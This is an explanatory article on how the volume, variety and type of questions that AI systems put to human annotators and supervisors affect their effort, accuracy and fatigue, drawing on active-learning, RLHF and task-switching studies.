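# How repeated and mixed questions from AI systems affect the people who answer them

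## Why do AI systems ask people questions, and how is the burden measured?

Many AI systems depend on people to answer questions. These may be about whether a photograph shows a dog, which of two draft replies is better, what an ambiguous instruction meant, or whether the system may delete a file. Each such question is a query, and a supervisor is a person whose answers direct the system, correct it or authorise its actions. One query takes little effort to answer, but a system that learns or acts all day can produce hundreds, and the supervisors' attention becomes scarce. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and psychology have studied how this affects people and the quality of their answers.

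### Four situations in which a system asks

The most familiar case is labelling, in which a person called an annotator labels or judges items one by one to help train or test a system. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from electricity supply, in which annotators study the diagram of a local power grid and rate how well it could cope with more solar generators, on a scale from very weak to very strong.

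A robot that learns from its user asks similar questions during a conversation. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had people teach a humanoid robot called Simon simple concepts made of paper cutouts, such as a "house", a pink triangle above a square. After seeing an example, Simon might ask, "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?", and the person would say whether the new arrangement was a house. This is a label query, a request to classify one item. Cakmak and Thomaz add two other types in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*. In a demonstration query, the robot asks the person to show how to do something. In a feature query, it asks whether some aspect of the task matters, such as the height at which it holds a cup.

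AI systems also ask questions to clarify an instruction. If someone tells an office assistant to move the meeting with Anna and the assistant finds two, it asks, "Tuesday's or Thursday's?" The last situation is the permission request, in which a system asks before it acts. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot that asks whether it should check if the car needs maintenance, and a user who tells it not to bother because the appointment is next week. A software agent asks the same kind of question when it seeks approval to run a command or send a message.

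Mistakes matter more in some of the four than in others. A wrong approval takes effect at once, while a wrong label is one among thousands and other labels can outweigh it.

### Choosing what to ask, and learning from the answers

Labels take time and money, so it pays to ask only for the useful ones. That is the idea of active learning: according to Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, a learning algorithm can reach higher accuracy from fewer labelled examples if it chooses the examples itself. A simple way of choosing is uncertainty sampling. The system works out how unsure it is about each unlabelled item and asks about the one with the highest uncertainty, often using entropy as the gauge:

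H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the system currently assigns to answer y. An email that a spam filter rates as 50% likely to be spam has an entropy of 1 bit. One rated 99% likely has about 0.08 bits, and the filter never asks the person about it. The robot Simon used a related method. It kept every rule that fitted the examples so far and looked for an arrangement where either answer would eliminate half of those rules.

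Items that a model classifies with low confidence are often hard for people too. *Beyond Labels* (2026) models human answers on the assumption that annotators are unsure near the boundary between two classes. An efficient strategy may therefore give annotators a stream of the hardest cases with few easy ones in between. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language technology, and those who had used active learning named hard cases as their biggest obstacle. The survey, which closed in January 2025, also suggests that labels were still in demand. Of the 138 respondents who had ever run short of labelled data, 94% agreed that a lack of it was still a limiting factor. The organisers had written directly to hundreds of people who had published on active learning, so the sample probably leans towards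 people who care about the problem.

Developers train AI systems on human feedback because it is very hard to write down a formula for a good answer to a complicated question, but people can often recognise one. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators answer comparison queries by choosing the better of two outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers use a reward model because it can score far more outputs than people could. But it can also learn annotators' bad habits, such as always choosing the longer reply when they are tired, and apply them well beyond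 the comparisons in which they appeared.

### The person as an oracle

Settles's definition calls the source of the labels an "oracle", with a human annotator as the example. Herde and colleagues spell out what traditional active learning packs into that word: a single annotator who is always available, knows the right answer to every query, never gets tired and charges the same each time. In symbols, if y is the true label of item x, then

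P(answer = y | x, t) = 1

for every item x and every time t. A milder version lets the annotator make mistakes, but at a fixed rate. Such an annotator misreads one handwritten digit in ten, whether the digit is a clear 8 or a 7 that looks like a 2, and whether it is the fifth of the day or the five-hundredth.

*From Theories to Queries* (2011) reports unexpected problems in real annotation projects, partly because practical conditions violated the assumptions of earlier work. Researchers still use oracles because a program that looks up the correct label can stand in for a person, which makes experiments cheap. Cakmak and colleagues observed in 2010 that most published gains from active learning came from automated oracles of this kind. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), human raters frequently gave different ratings to pieces of behaviour that had earned similar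 scores in the task, but simulated raters did not.

Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) turned this into a general objection in *Power to the People*, a review of interactive machine learning. Their main evidence, in a section headed "Users Are People, Not Oracles", is the work with Simon. People found the robot's constant stream of questions annoying and one-sided, and some said that they would "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. Users of an experimental film recommender reacted similarly. Amershi and colleagues concluded that people are not necessarily willing to tell a computer repeatedly whether it is right, and that designers have to allow for frustration and for whether it is a good moment to interrupt.

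The Simon experiment found more benefits from questions than the review suggests. Twenty-four people each taught the robot, Simon, under four conditions: it asked no questions, asked after every label, asked only when the person's examples had stopped being informative, or asked only when the person said, "Do you have any questions?" The robot learned better in all three versions with questions. Without them, only six of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. People also rated all three as more enjoyable than the silent robot, and most clearly preferred the version in which they invited the questions. Constant questioning was rated the easiest way to teach. One participant said it was easy "because I didn't have to think", which is worrying because a teacher who has stopped thinking may also miss mistakes.

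Practice and the difficulty of the concepts could explain some of the differences between the ways of teaching, because everyone started with the silent robot and each way of teaching had its own concept. Each person also taught only four concepts, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would react after teaching dozens. It supports the complaint that people lose control under a barrage of questions, but it doesn't show that they dislike being asked questions by a machine.

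Baraka and colleagues write that current algorithms still often treat teachers as static, reliable sources of information, although real teachers change their methods and become tired or frustrated. They think a learning robot should, among other things, place a low mental and physical load on its teacher. They state that their paper, which grew out of three workshops, is not a systematic survey, so its claims about current algorithms rest on the judgement of 19 specialists. Some recent methods drop part of the oracle assumption. For instance, the algorithm in *Beyond Labels* weighs the information a query provides against the effort of answering it, because some types of query place a greater load on people than others.

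### How many, how varied, and for how long

Suppose a system asks one person 200 questions. It could ask only for labels, all in one morning. It could mix requests for labels, comparisons and permission, also in one morning. Or it could ask five questions per working day for eight weeks. The total is the same in each case, but there is little reason to expect the same effect on the person.

Work on active learning has dealt mostly with the number of questions. Herde and colleagues write its goal as minimising the combined cost of the model's mistakes and of annotation. In the simplest scheme, the annotation cost is a fixed amount per answer. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no rating is fast and takes little effort, but carries so little information that a robot needs more of them.

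Variety and duration have had much less attention. Herde and colleagues knew of no annotator model that covered queries about more than one item at a time, and most models assumed that performance stayed constant throughout the job, which leaves out both learning and fatigue. Their survey also warns that a constant stream of queries of one type may annoy people. Some mixing might therefore help, but each change of type may also add to the burden. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021) describes a feedback loop in which the way a system queries its teacher can affect the answer, which becomes training data and influences how the system behaves next.

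### Measuring the burden

Answering questions takes time and mental effort. Questions can also produce wrong answers or none, and over a long period they may leave a person frustrated or worn down. Researchers use several measures because one of these harms can increase without the others.

Response time, from the appearance of a query to the answer, is the easiest measure to record. Where annotation time is the main expense, developers try to predict it from the material. For example, Herde and colleagues mention a scheme that priced voice mail labelling at one US cent per second of recording. Response time is an ambiguous sign of burden, because a quick answer may mean an easy question or a careless click, and a slow one may mean hard thought or a phone call. It also leaves out the time the person then needs to get back to other work.

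Effort is harder to measure. Cognitive load is the share of a person's limited working memory and attention that a task takes up, and researchers commonly estimate it by asking people to rate the task. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988, uses six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, the person's own performance, effort and frustration. Participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7 after the rating task. The work may have been light, but a low average can also hide a high score on one scale. A person who marks five of the scales at 1 and frustration at 7 averages 2.0. A single questionnaire at the end also relies on memory and cannot show when the work became tiring.

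A secondary task measures burden without relying on memory. While people answer queries, they also press a key whenever they hear a tone, and slower presses suggest that the queries take up more attention. But the tone task adds to the burden. People can also keep up their performance on one task by neglecting the other, so the reaction times mean little unless the experimenter also looks at the answers.

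People running an annotation project can find wrong answers by including questions they already know the answers to, hidden among the others. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) calls these "golden questions". They work for facts, but less well for matters of taste or judgement, where there is no known correct answer to check against. An annotator who learns to spot them can also answer only those questions carefully.

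Without an answer key, researchers measure agreement between annotators instead. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that in early work on language models, agreement was 76% among OpenAI's annotators and 63% among Anthropic's. OpenAI had chosen its annotators for their agreement with one another, which explains some of the gap. If each choice was between two equally popular answers, chance alone would produce 50% agreement.

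High agreement can be worse than uninformative. Imagine two annotators who have stopped reading and who each click "acceptable" on a random 95% of items. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance. For these two annotators both are 90.5%, so kappa is 0. The correction fails if both of them follow the same shortcut, such as picking the longer reply, because then they really do agree more than chance would predict. Disagreement is ambiguous as well, since careful people can want different things. In practice readers often cannot even begin this argument: *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review which found that most major papers on learning from human feedback gave no agreement statistics in their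 methods sections.

Compliance is the share of queries that a person answers. Cakmak and colleagues counted a query as answered if the person labelled the requested example on the next turn. The version of the robot Simon that asked constantly had the highest compliance, although they had expected it to have the lowest. The higher overall rate was misleading, because people turned down a larger share of the queries that would have taught the robot something than they did with the other versions. Compliance also doesn't measure how carefully people answer. A permission request that someone approves unread counts as answered, so the measure is nearly useless for detecting approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests with little or no checking after many of them.

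The available tools are weak at measuring strain that builds up slowly. Frustration scales and written comments can detect annoyance within a session, but Baraka and colleagues note that the field still needs long-term evaluations to connect short studies with real use. Longer studies would have a different problem, because the people who mind the questions most may leave, and later measurements would then come only from those who could put up with them.

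## How much effort does each kind of question take?

A yes-or-no question is usually quicker to answer than a request for a demonstration. Few other generalisations about query types hold everywhere, because effort depends so much on the material. People can choose the better of two captions in a moment but need minutes to choose between two legal memos. The effort people report also sometimes doesn't match the time they took.

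### Showing, categorizing, sorting and evaluating

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) makes the most direct comparison of query types. It groups the ways people teach machines into four archetypes. In Showing, the person gives a demonstration. In Categorizing, they give one item a label or a reward. In Sorting, they rank items or choose between two. In Evaluating, they correct a piece of behaviour or mark which parts of it were good or bad. The first three correspond to demonstration, label and comparison queries.

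The number of possible answers varies widely between kinds of question. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down question has two, and so does a choice between two items. Ranking N items has N! possible answers, which is 120 for five items. A demonstration with T steps and k possible actions at each step has kᵀ, which is about a million for ten steps and four actions. Koppol and colleagues expected cognitive load to rise with the number of possible answers and with how much the person has to supply.

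The experiment involved 144 online workers, half of whom worked with a lunar lander game and half with one-word captions for photographs. For Showing, workers flew the craft with the keyboard or typed a caption. For Categorizing, they gave a video of a flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or approved or rejected a caption. For Sorting, they picked the better of two flights or two captions. For Evaluating, they marked the best stretch of a flight with a slider, or selected the squares of the photograph that best justified a caption.

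Every participant answered all four types of question, and the experimenters balanced the order across participants. Each type came in its own block, with instructions, practice and then five questions. The experiment compares the types but doesn't mix them, so it can't show how much effort switching between them adds.

Koppol and colleagues measured cognitive load with a secondary task, in which participants pressed a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, and with participants' ratings of their mental effort on a nine-point scale after each block.

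Both groups found Evaluating more demanding than each of the other types (p < 0.001 in every comparison), and also more frustrating, more needlessly complex and harder to use. It took the longest to answer too. Response times differed between types in both groups, but much more in the caption group (F(3, 213) = 166.29) than in the lander group (F(3, 213) = 28.79). A larger F means that the differences between types were larger relative to the remaining variation. The lander group also rated Sorting as harder than Categorizing and took longer over it, though some of the extra time may have come from the second video.

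The key-press times don't match the difficulty ratings. In the lander group, people reacted more slowly during Showing than during Categorizing. In the caption group, they reacted fastest during Evaluating, which they rated hardest. Koppol and colleagues suggest that slow questions gave people more opportunities to respond to the circle. During Showing, people were also steering a spacecraft with the keyboard, so they may have pressed the key late because their hands were busy rather than because the question took more mental effort.

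Evaluating was probably the hardest of the four archetypes as tested, based on the ratings, frustration scores and response times, which were all consistent on this point. But the experiment had only one version of each archetype in each domain, so an awkward slider or grid could explain part of the result. Koppol and colleagues also estimated performance from speed and self-reported confidence, so it is unclear whether the harder archetypes produced worse answers.

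Showing was surprisingly among the easiest to use, although it has by far the most possible answers. The lander group liked it best, followed by Sorting, Categorizing and Evaluating. The caption group preferred Categorizing, then Sorting, Showing and Evaluating. Koppol and colleagues think that people take mental shortcuts, since nobody captions a photograph by going through every word they know. Flying the lander was also a game, which may have helped.

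### Answering a robot

Cakmak and Thomaz timed people's answers to a physical robot, a humanoid named Simon. Eighteen people taught Simon to pour cereal, add salt to a salad and pour a soft drink. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two scripted questions about it. For the cereal, Simon used label queries, in which it poured and asked, "Can I pour cereal like this?" For the salt, it used demonstration queries, in which it moved its hand to a new starting position and asked the person to show it what to do from there. For the drink, it used feature queries, such as asking whether it could pour from different heights.

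| Query type | Time for the robot to ask | Time for the person to answer | Total | People who ranked it easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.11 s | 3.31 s | 17.42 s | 10 of 18 |
| Demonstration | 7.36 s | 24.07 s | 31.43 s | 3 of 18 |
| Feature | 9.56 s | 7.17 s | 16.73 s | 5 of 18 |

The average time for feature queries is misleadingly high because a few people didn't understand the question and the experimenter had to repeat it. Without those cases, the average falls to 4.07 seconds, close to the average for label queries.

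Answering time also excludes the time a person waits before they can answer. Simon had to act out a whole pour before anyone could judge it, so a label query occupied a person for about as long as a feature query did. Someone reviewing a video has a similar wait, unlike an annotator looking at a photograph.

Thirteen of the 18 people thought feature queries were the smartest questions. Label queries got the most votes for easiest, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and four people ranked label queries as the hardest. One participant said the question about the drink "actually made me think". Another couldn't answer yes or no to the question about pouring heights because it depended. An easy format can also leave out information. One person told Simon yes, then wrote in the questionnaire that the method would work only with a full box of cereal.

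Feature queries seem to come naturally to people as learners, though they are evidently not always easy to answer. When Cakmak and Thomaz had 12 people learn simple tasks from videos and ask whatever they liked, 82% of the questions were feature queries.

Cakmak and Thomaz tested each query type with only one skill because they considered the skills very similar. Any confusion about pouring a drink would therefore look like an effect of feature queries. Differences between the skills can hardly explain why demonstrations took 24 seconds and labels took three, but they make the small difference between label and feature queries hard to interpret.

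Demonstrations can also be physically tiring, especially if the person has to guide a robot's arm by hand. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compares NASA-TLX workload scores from 12 people who answered comparison queries with scores from 12 others who had guided an arm in an earlier experiment. Average physical demand was 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.205). Without the physical scale, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. Choosing between two movements is clearly less physically demanding than guiding an arm, but it is uncertain whether it also takes less mental effort, since groups of 12 are too small to detect a modest difference.

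The effort a type of question takes can also depend on how the system asks it. Merker and colleagues found that people had a lower workload and found comparisons easier when the robot told them which aspect it was unsure about, such as the distance between a coffee mug and a person. But some participants disliked having to concentrate on one aspect, and the group did not significantly prefer the version with explanations. In *CRED* (2026), all participants chose between pairs of robot movements, but their median workload was 1.83 with one method of selecting the pairs and 2.33 and 2.67 with two others.

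### Long answers

Judging captions or cereal is a poor guide to judging what language models write, because most of the work in judging that writing is reading. Reading and comparing two long texts seems harder than reading and scoring one, so the annotators in *POLARIS* (2026), a study of long stories written by small models, scored each story separately, taking about 8 to 15 minutes per story. The study did not test whether comparing is harder.

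Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed both methods in *JudgmentBench* and found the opposite. They had 51 lawyers judge AI-written legal work, such as advice to a client or a summary of a court order. For each task, a lawyer received three versions of different intended quality and either compared them in pairs or scored each one against a rubric, a list of specific criteria with points attached. The median time was 4.73 minutes for a rubric score and 1.92 minutes for a comparison. Both methods required three judgements per task, so a whole task took very roughly 14 minutes with the rubric and six with comparisons.

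A rubric is a set of label queries, one for each criterion, so it is unsurprisingly slow to fill in. The lawyer also had less new text to read as the comparisons went on, because both documents in the last pair had appeared in earlier pairs. These timings don't show that one comparison is quicker than one simple label.

The comparisons matched the intended order of quality 66.9% of the time, and the rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. But the better documents also tended to be longer, so Yang and colleagues ran another 300 comparisons in which they reversed which document was longer. They estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Length can be a sign of thorough legal work, but judging by it can also be a shortcut, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts may explain some of the comparisons'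 speed.

Comparison queries can take a lot of effort, even though the answer is a single click. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six people compared pairs of AI answers to programming questions, judging seven aspects of each pair on behalf of an imagined user. They called the work "difficult" and "exhaustive", and although each had only 12 pairs to judge, several said they had skimmed parts of the longest answers and relied on rules of thumb. The annotators in *Spoiler Alert* (2026) also found their task very demanding. They had to compare a predicted ending of two or three sentences with a continuation of up to 2,000 words, rereading the start of the story each time. Both tasks were unusually awkward, however, and neither study compared them with another query type.

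### Effort per query, effort per unit of information, and felt ease

"Effort" can mean the time and attention a single query takes, the total time and attention a system needs from people to learn a given thing, or how hard the work feels. A query type can take little effort by one of these measures and a lot by another.

Simon's requests for a demonstration took 7.3 times as long to answer as its label queries. If only answering time matters, a demonstration has to teach the robot as much as about seven labels to be worth requesting. If the person's waiting time counts as well, the ratio is only 1.8. Cakmak and Thomaz didn't measure how much each answer would have taught the robot, so we can't tell from their experiment which type of question taught more for the time it took.

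Even among questions of the same type, the number asked is an unreliable measure of effort. Some sentences take much longer to label than others, and the time is hard to predict. A system that selects the most informative sentences may well select ones that are slow to label, so it can reduce the number of labels without saving the annotator any time. A system can't weigh information against effort if it assumes every label takes the same effort.

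Once a person has read a long text, asking them for more feedback can be worthwhile. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators compare pairs of long AI answers, which took an average of 419 seconds per pair. Having them also highlight passages they liked or disliked and tick their reasons raised the time to 455 seconds, or 9% more. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite produced another pair of worse and better texts for training. This gave about ten training pairs instead of one, which cut the annotator's time per training pair from 419 seconds to about 44.

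Ten pairs from one reading may not hold ten times as much information as one pair, and CH-Wang and colleagues caution against just counting them. The quality of the trained model is a better test. In human comparisons, the model trained on the rewrites reached an Elo rating, the kind of score used in chess, of 1,634. The model trained on plain comparisons reached 1,465, although the margin of error on that gap was wide. Highlighting passages is a form of Evaluating, the type of question people disliked most in the experiment by Koppol and colleagues. In the CH-Wang study, highlighting added only half a minute, presumably because the annotators had already read both answers closely enough to compare them. The timings don't show whether it was more tiring.

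Other questions are easy to answer, but the system has to ask too many of them. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) reports a study of ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. They watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and gave their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them. Each participant tried three methods. A questionnaire took an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds, and commenting freely, by speech or text, took 6 minutes 16 seconds. Comparing every possible pair of settings required 153 comparisons. The experimenters stopped this task after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue, when people had completed only about 41.

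That is about 44 seconds per comparison. At the same pace, all 153 pairs would have taken nearly two hours. Because n options make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, 18 options make 153 pairs, and doubling the number of options roughly quadruples the number of questions.

A system can ask about fewer pairs by assuming that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Even so, no method can guarantee a complete ranking of 18 options in fewer than 53 comparisons (log₂(18!), rounded up), which would take about 39 minutes at 44 seconds each. Shankar and colleagues question the assumption. A person might prefer a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, yet hate a fast, silent robot because it startles them.

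Exhaustive comparison is an extreme case, though, and most systems don't need a complete ranking. Merker and colleagues asked only ten comparison queries per task, because their robot had already learned from demonstrations and had one aspect left to resolve. Shankar and colleagues argue that even well-chosen comparisons demand too much of people with severe impairments, but their experiment didn't include such comparisons. They also couldn't check which of the three methods led to the best robot behaviour, because nobody finished the exhaustive comparisons.

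Shankar and colleagues found that free comments took two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but on average participants rated them as less mentally and physically demanding. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher for the comments. They attribute this to one person who had come straight from the half-hour of comparisons and was still exhausted. The study had only ten participants, and without that person, both averages were lower for the comments than for the questionnaire.

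## Does switching between kinds of question cause errors?

In laboratory experiments, people answer more slowly and usually make more mistakes just after switching tasks. Online workers who switch between small tasks also slow down, but researchers have mostly not found a matching rise in mistakes. These effects appear within a single session. Over weeks, people who do varied work may end up faster than people who repeat one task.

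### How psychologists measure the cost

In *Costs of a Predictable Switch between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, Rogers and Monsell (1995) showed people a letter and a digit together, such as "G 7". One task was to classify the digit as even or odd, and the other was to classify the letter as a consonant or a vowel.

Suppose the left key means "even" in the digit task and "consonant" in the letter task, and the right key means "odd" or "vowel". "G 7" requires the right key in the digit task and the left key in the letter task, so a person who keeps doing the old task after a switch will press the wrong key. "G 4" requires the left key in both tasks, so a person who makes the same mistake still presses the correct key, and the experimenter doesn't see the mistake.

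Psychologists calculate two costs from such experiments, both by subtraction:

switch cost = average time on switches − average time on repeats in the same mixed stream

mixing cost = average time on repeats in a mixed stream − average time in a block of one task

A switch is a question of a different type from the one before, and a repeat is a question of the same type. The same subtractions work with error rates instead of times. Mixing cost exists because people answering a mixed stream have to keep several tasks in mind and stay ready to change, even when the next question is a repeat. According to LaPlume and colleagues (2022), mixing cost tends to be larger than switch cost, so an experiment that measures only switch cost can miss more than half of the effect of mixing.

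In five of Rogers and Monsell's six experiments, the task changed on every second trial, and in the last it changed on every fourth, so participants always knew when a change was due. A longer pause before the next pair of characters reduced the switch cost, but pauses beyond about 0.6 seconds brought no further reduction. A large switch cost remained even after 1.2 seconds of preparation, though it affected only the first trial of the new task.

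Luria cites a 2005 experiment in which some of the impairment from switching remained even after ten seconds of preparation. *Task Switching* (Monsell, 2003), a review of such experiments, reports that people answer substantially more slowly just after a switch and usually make more errors.

### Setting up the new task and letting go of the old one

One explanation is that people need time to set up the new task. They have to recall the rule, move their attention from the digit to the letter and remember what each key now means. That fits the finding that preparation helps. Rogers and Monsell attributed the effect of switching that remained after preparation to a part of the set-up that people can't complete until the next item appears.

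The other explanation is interference from the old task. Yin, Chen and Sun (2014), in *Monetary Interventions in Crowdsourcing Task Switching*, used two tasks that could plausibly interfere in this way. Workers saw the name of a colour, such as "red", in letters that might be blue, and had to either read the word or name the colour of the letters. A person who has just read a series of words and is then asked for the colour of the letters has to resist answering "red".

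Experiments with three tasks provide some evidence of interference. *Task Switching and Task Alternation* describes a finding that people take longer to switch when they return to a task they have just left (A, B, A) than when they move on to a third (C, B, A). If setting up task A were the only difficulty, the switch should take about as long in both sequences. The difference may be because people suppress task A when they leave it and then have to overcome that suppression when they return.

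Monsell thinks both explanations are partly right. If so, telling a supervisor that the next question will be a comparison should help them get ready, but it probably won't remove the whole effect of switching. Moving back and forth between two types may also be harder than you would expect from the number of switches, because every switch returns the person to the type they have just left.

### A stream of 200 questions

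Suppose a person takes 4.0 seconds per question in a block of one type, but in a mixed stream takes 4.4 seconds on repeats and 5.2 seconds on switches. The mixing cost is then 0.4 seconds and the switch cost is 0.8 seconds.

A system now asks 200 questions of four types in random order, with each type equally likely. Whatever the last question was, three of the four types would be a change, so about three-quarters of the questions are switches. The average time is

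0.75 × 5.2 + 0.25 × 4.4 = 5.0 seconds,

and the whole stream takes about 1,000 seconds instead of 800. Of the extra 200 seconds, 80 come from the mixing cost, which applies to all 200 questions, and 120 come from the switch cost on about 150 of them.

Other arrangements fall in between. All of these totals use the same invented times and assume that the four types are equally quick to answer:

| Order of the questions | Share that are switches | Average time | Total for 200 |
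|---|---|---|---|
| One type only | 0% | 4.0 s | 800 s |
| Four types, in runs of five | 20% | 4.56 s | 912 s |
| Two types, in random order | 50% | 4.8 s | 960 s |
| Four types, in random order | 75% | 5.0 s | 1,000 s |

Four blocks of 50 questions would take only about 804 seconds, because the person changes question type just three times and doesn't need to stay ready to switch. Runs of five save less because the mixing cost still applies to every question. Here the switch cost is larger than the mixing cost. If the mixing cost were larger, as LaPlume and colleagues say it tends to be, short runs would recover an even smaller share of the lost time.

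### From fractions of a second to real work

Laboratory tasks of this kind take around a second, and switching adds a fraction of that. If switching added the same amount of time to longer tasks, the delay would hardly matter. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* needed nearly two minutes for a typical comparison of legal documents, so an extra half-second would have added less than half a percent.

But switching between real tasks seems to slow people down more than that. Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016), in *Chain Reactions*, gave online workers three small editing tasks in a row. In the first experiment, with 183 people, some workers did the same operation on three different sentences, while others did three different operations on one sentence. In the easy version, all workers ended with the same task on the same sentence, which was to look for a word that appeared twice in a row. This took an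 average of 14.9 seconds after two tasks of the same kind and 18.5 seconds, or 24% longer, after two tasks of other kinds. The slower group had already worked on that sentence twice, but this evidently didn't make up for the change of operation.

The result was different for harder tasks, which ended with paraphrasing a sentence for a five-year-old. Changing the operation did not significantly affect how long people took. They also found the paraphrase less mentally demanding when they had already worked on the same sentence (rated 3.85 against 4.95). In these tasks, understanding the sentence probably took more effort than remembering what to do with it. An AI system that needs several kinds of feedback on a long document may therefore do better to ask for all of it at once, even though each question then requires a different operation from the last.

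A second experiment, with 173 people, tested changes in difficulty. Each person worked on a single sentence throughout. The final task took 46.5 seconds on average after two tasks of similar difficulty, and 61.5 seconds after two that were much easier or much harder. People who had done no earlier tasks took 64.6 seconds, so there was no sign that changing difficulty was worse than having no earlier tasks. Comparing a switch with a repeat therefore partly measures how much it helps to do similar tasks first.

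Delays between tasks can also slow people down. *The Effects of Sequence and Delay on Crowd Work* (Lasecki, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015) studied task order and waiting time together. According to Cai and colleagues' summary, it found that putting related small tasks or delays into a sequence can hurt workers' performance. A worker who waits between tasks may forget some of the context, a problem closer to resuming interrupted work than to switching between kinds of question.

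The largest body of evidence comes from a Japanese bank, where Staats and Gino (2012), in *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks*, analysed 598,393 tasks done by 111 workers who processed home loan applications over two and a half years. The work had 17 stages, such as checking a scan against the original document or typing in data from a form, and the average task took 2.74 minutes. After a worker changed stage, the first task took 9 to 10% longer than later tasks in a run (about 16 seconds for a task of average length), and the second took about 6% longer (about 10 seconds).

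Measured in seconds, these delays are far longer than those in the laboratory, and the bank's workers also took longer to recover, probably because they had more to set up. A person in the laboratory has to recall one rule, while a bank worker has to navigate a different form and remember what belongs in each field. For a supervisor, the effect of switching probably depends on how much changes along with the question type. Two yes-or-no questions about the same photograph should be easy to alternate between, but a label query and a permission request may come with different screens, background material and standards for a good answer.

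Even a long delay after each change adds little to the total working time if changes are rare. Only 7% of the bank's tasks came straight after a change of stage, so the slower restarts added roughly 1%. A random stream of four query types would have about ten times as many changes.

### Slower, but not clearly less accurate

All three experiments in *Chain Reactions* found no difference in the quality of work on the final task. In an earlier experiment, *Task Sequence Design*, Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) also found that people did a given kind of task about equally well whether it followed an easier or a harder one. They point out that this is inconsistent with what task-switching research predicts.

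The bank's records also hint that switching between stages has little effect on errors. Two people typed in the same data independently, and the bank rejected the work if their entries differed. It rejected about 3% of tasks, and the correlation between a change of stage and a rejection was −0.02, which is practically zero. This is weak evidence because the correlation doesn't adjust for differences between the stages, and only the data-entry stages had this check.

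People who set their own pace may be able to avoid mistakes by slowing down. The colour-word experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests that they may make more mistakes when they feel they have to hurry. The 1,268 workers each did 96 tasks, and some could earn two extra cents on certain tasks by answering correctly within a second. Workers offered the bonus answered those tasks faster without becoming less accurate, but they also sped up on the tasks that had no bonus, where their accuracy fell slightly. A supervisor with a long queue and a deadline may also answer quickly after a switch and make a few more mistakes. However, the experiment didn't show that switching caused the workers' mistakes.

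The experiments may also have been too small to detect such an effect. If switching raised the share of wrong answers from 4% to 6%, an experiment with one scored answer per person would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The groups in *Chain Reactions* had roughly 30 to 45 people. An increase of that size would still matter in a system that collects 100,000 labels, because it would mean 2,000 more wrong ones.

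For supervisors of AI systems, the most useful comparison would present the same queries in blocks of one kind and in a mixed order. Difallah, Demartini and Cudré-Mauroux (2016), in *Scheduling Human Intelligence Tasks in Multi-Tenant Crowd-Powered Systems*, came close to this with online workers. They reproduced the pattern of an hour's real activity on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, using 286 tasks such as tagging images, classifying butterflies and correcting spelling. Some workers chose among 28 separate batches, each with one kind of task, while others received tasks from a mixed queue.

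Workers were slightly faster in the separate batches, but Difallah and colleagues call the difference minimal. They focused on speed and did not try to account for quality. Workers could also choose which version to join and leave at any time, so people who dislike switching could have avoided the mixed queue. If so, the results would make mixing look less disruptive than it is for an employee who has to answer whatever arrives.

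None of these experiments compared grouped and mixed queries from an AI system. Koppol and colleagues had suitable materials but kept each type of query in its own block. A direct test could ask one group of people for labels, comparisons and permission in separate blocks, and ask another group the same questions in random order. It would need enough questions with known answers to measure accuracy as well as response time. For now, it is reasonable to expect people answering short queries to slow down after each change of type, but the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and the effect on accuracy is even more uncertain.

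### Why variety can still help

The bank's records also support varying the work. Staats and Gino used their statistical model to compare two imaginary workers who each complete 100 tasks a day. One does a single kind of task, and the other does 25 of each of four kinds. In the model, the specialist is slightly faster by the end of one day, completing the hundredth task 3.7% faster than average, compared with 2.3% for the other worker. After 100 such days, however, the worker with varied tasks is 23% faster than the specialist.

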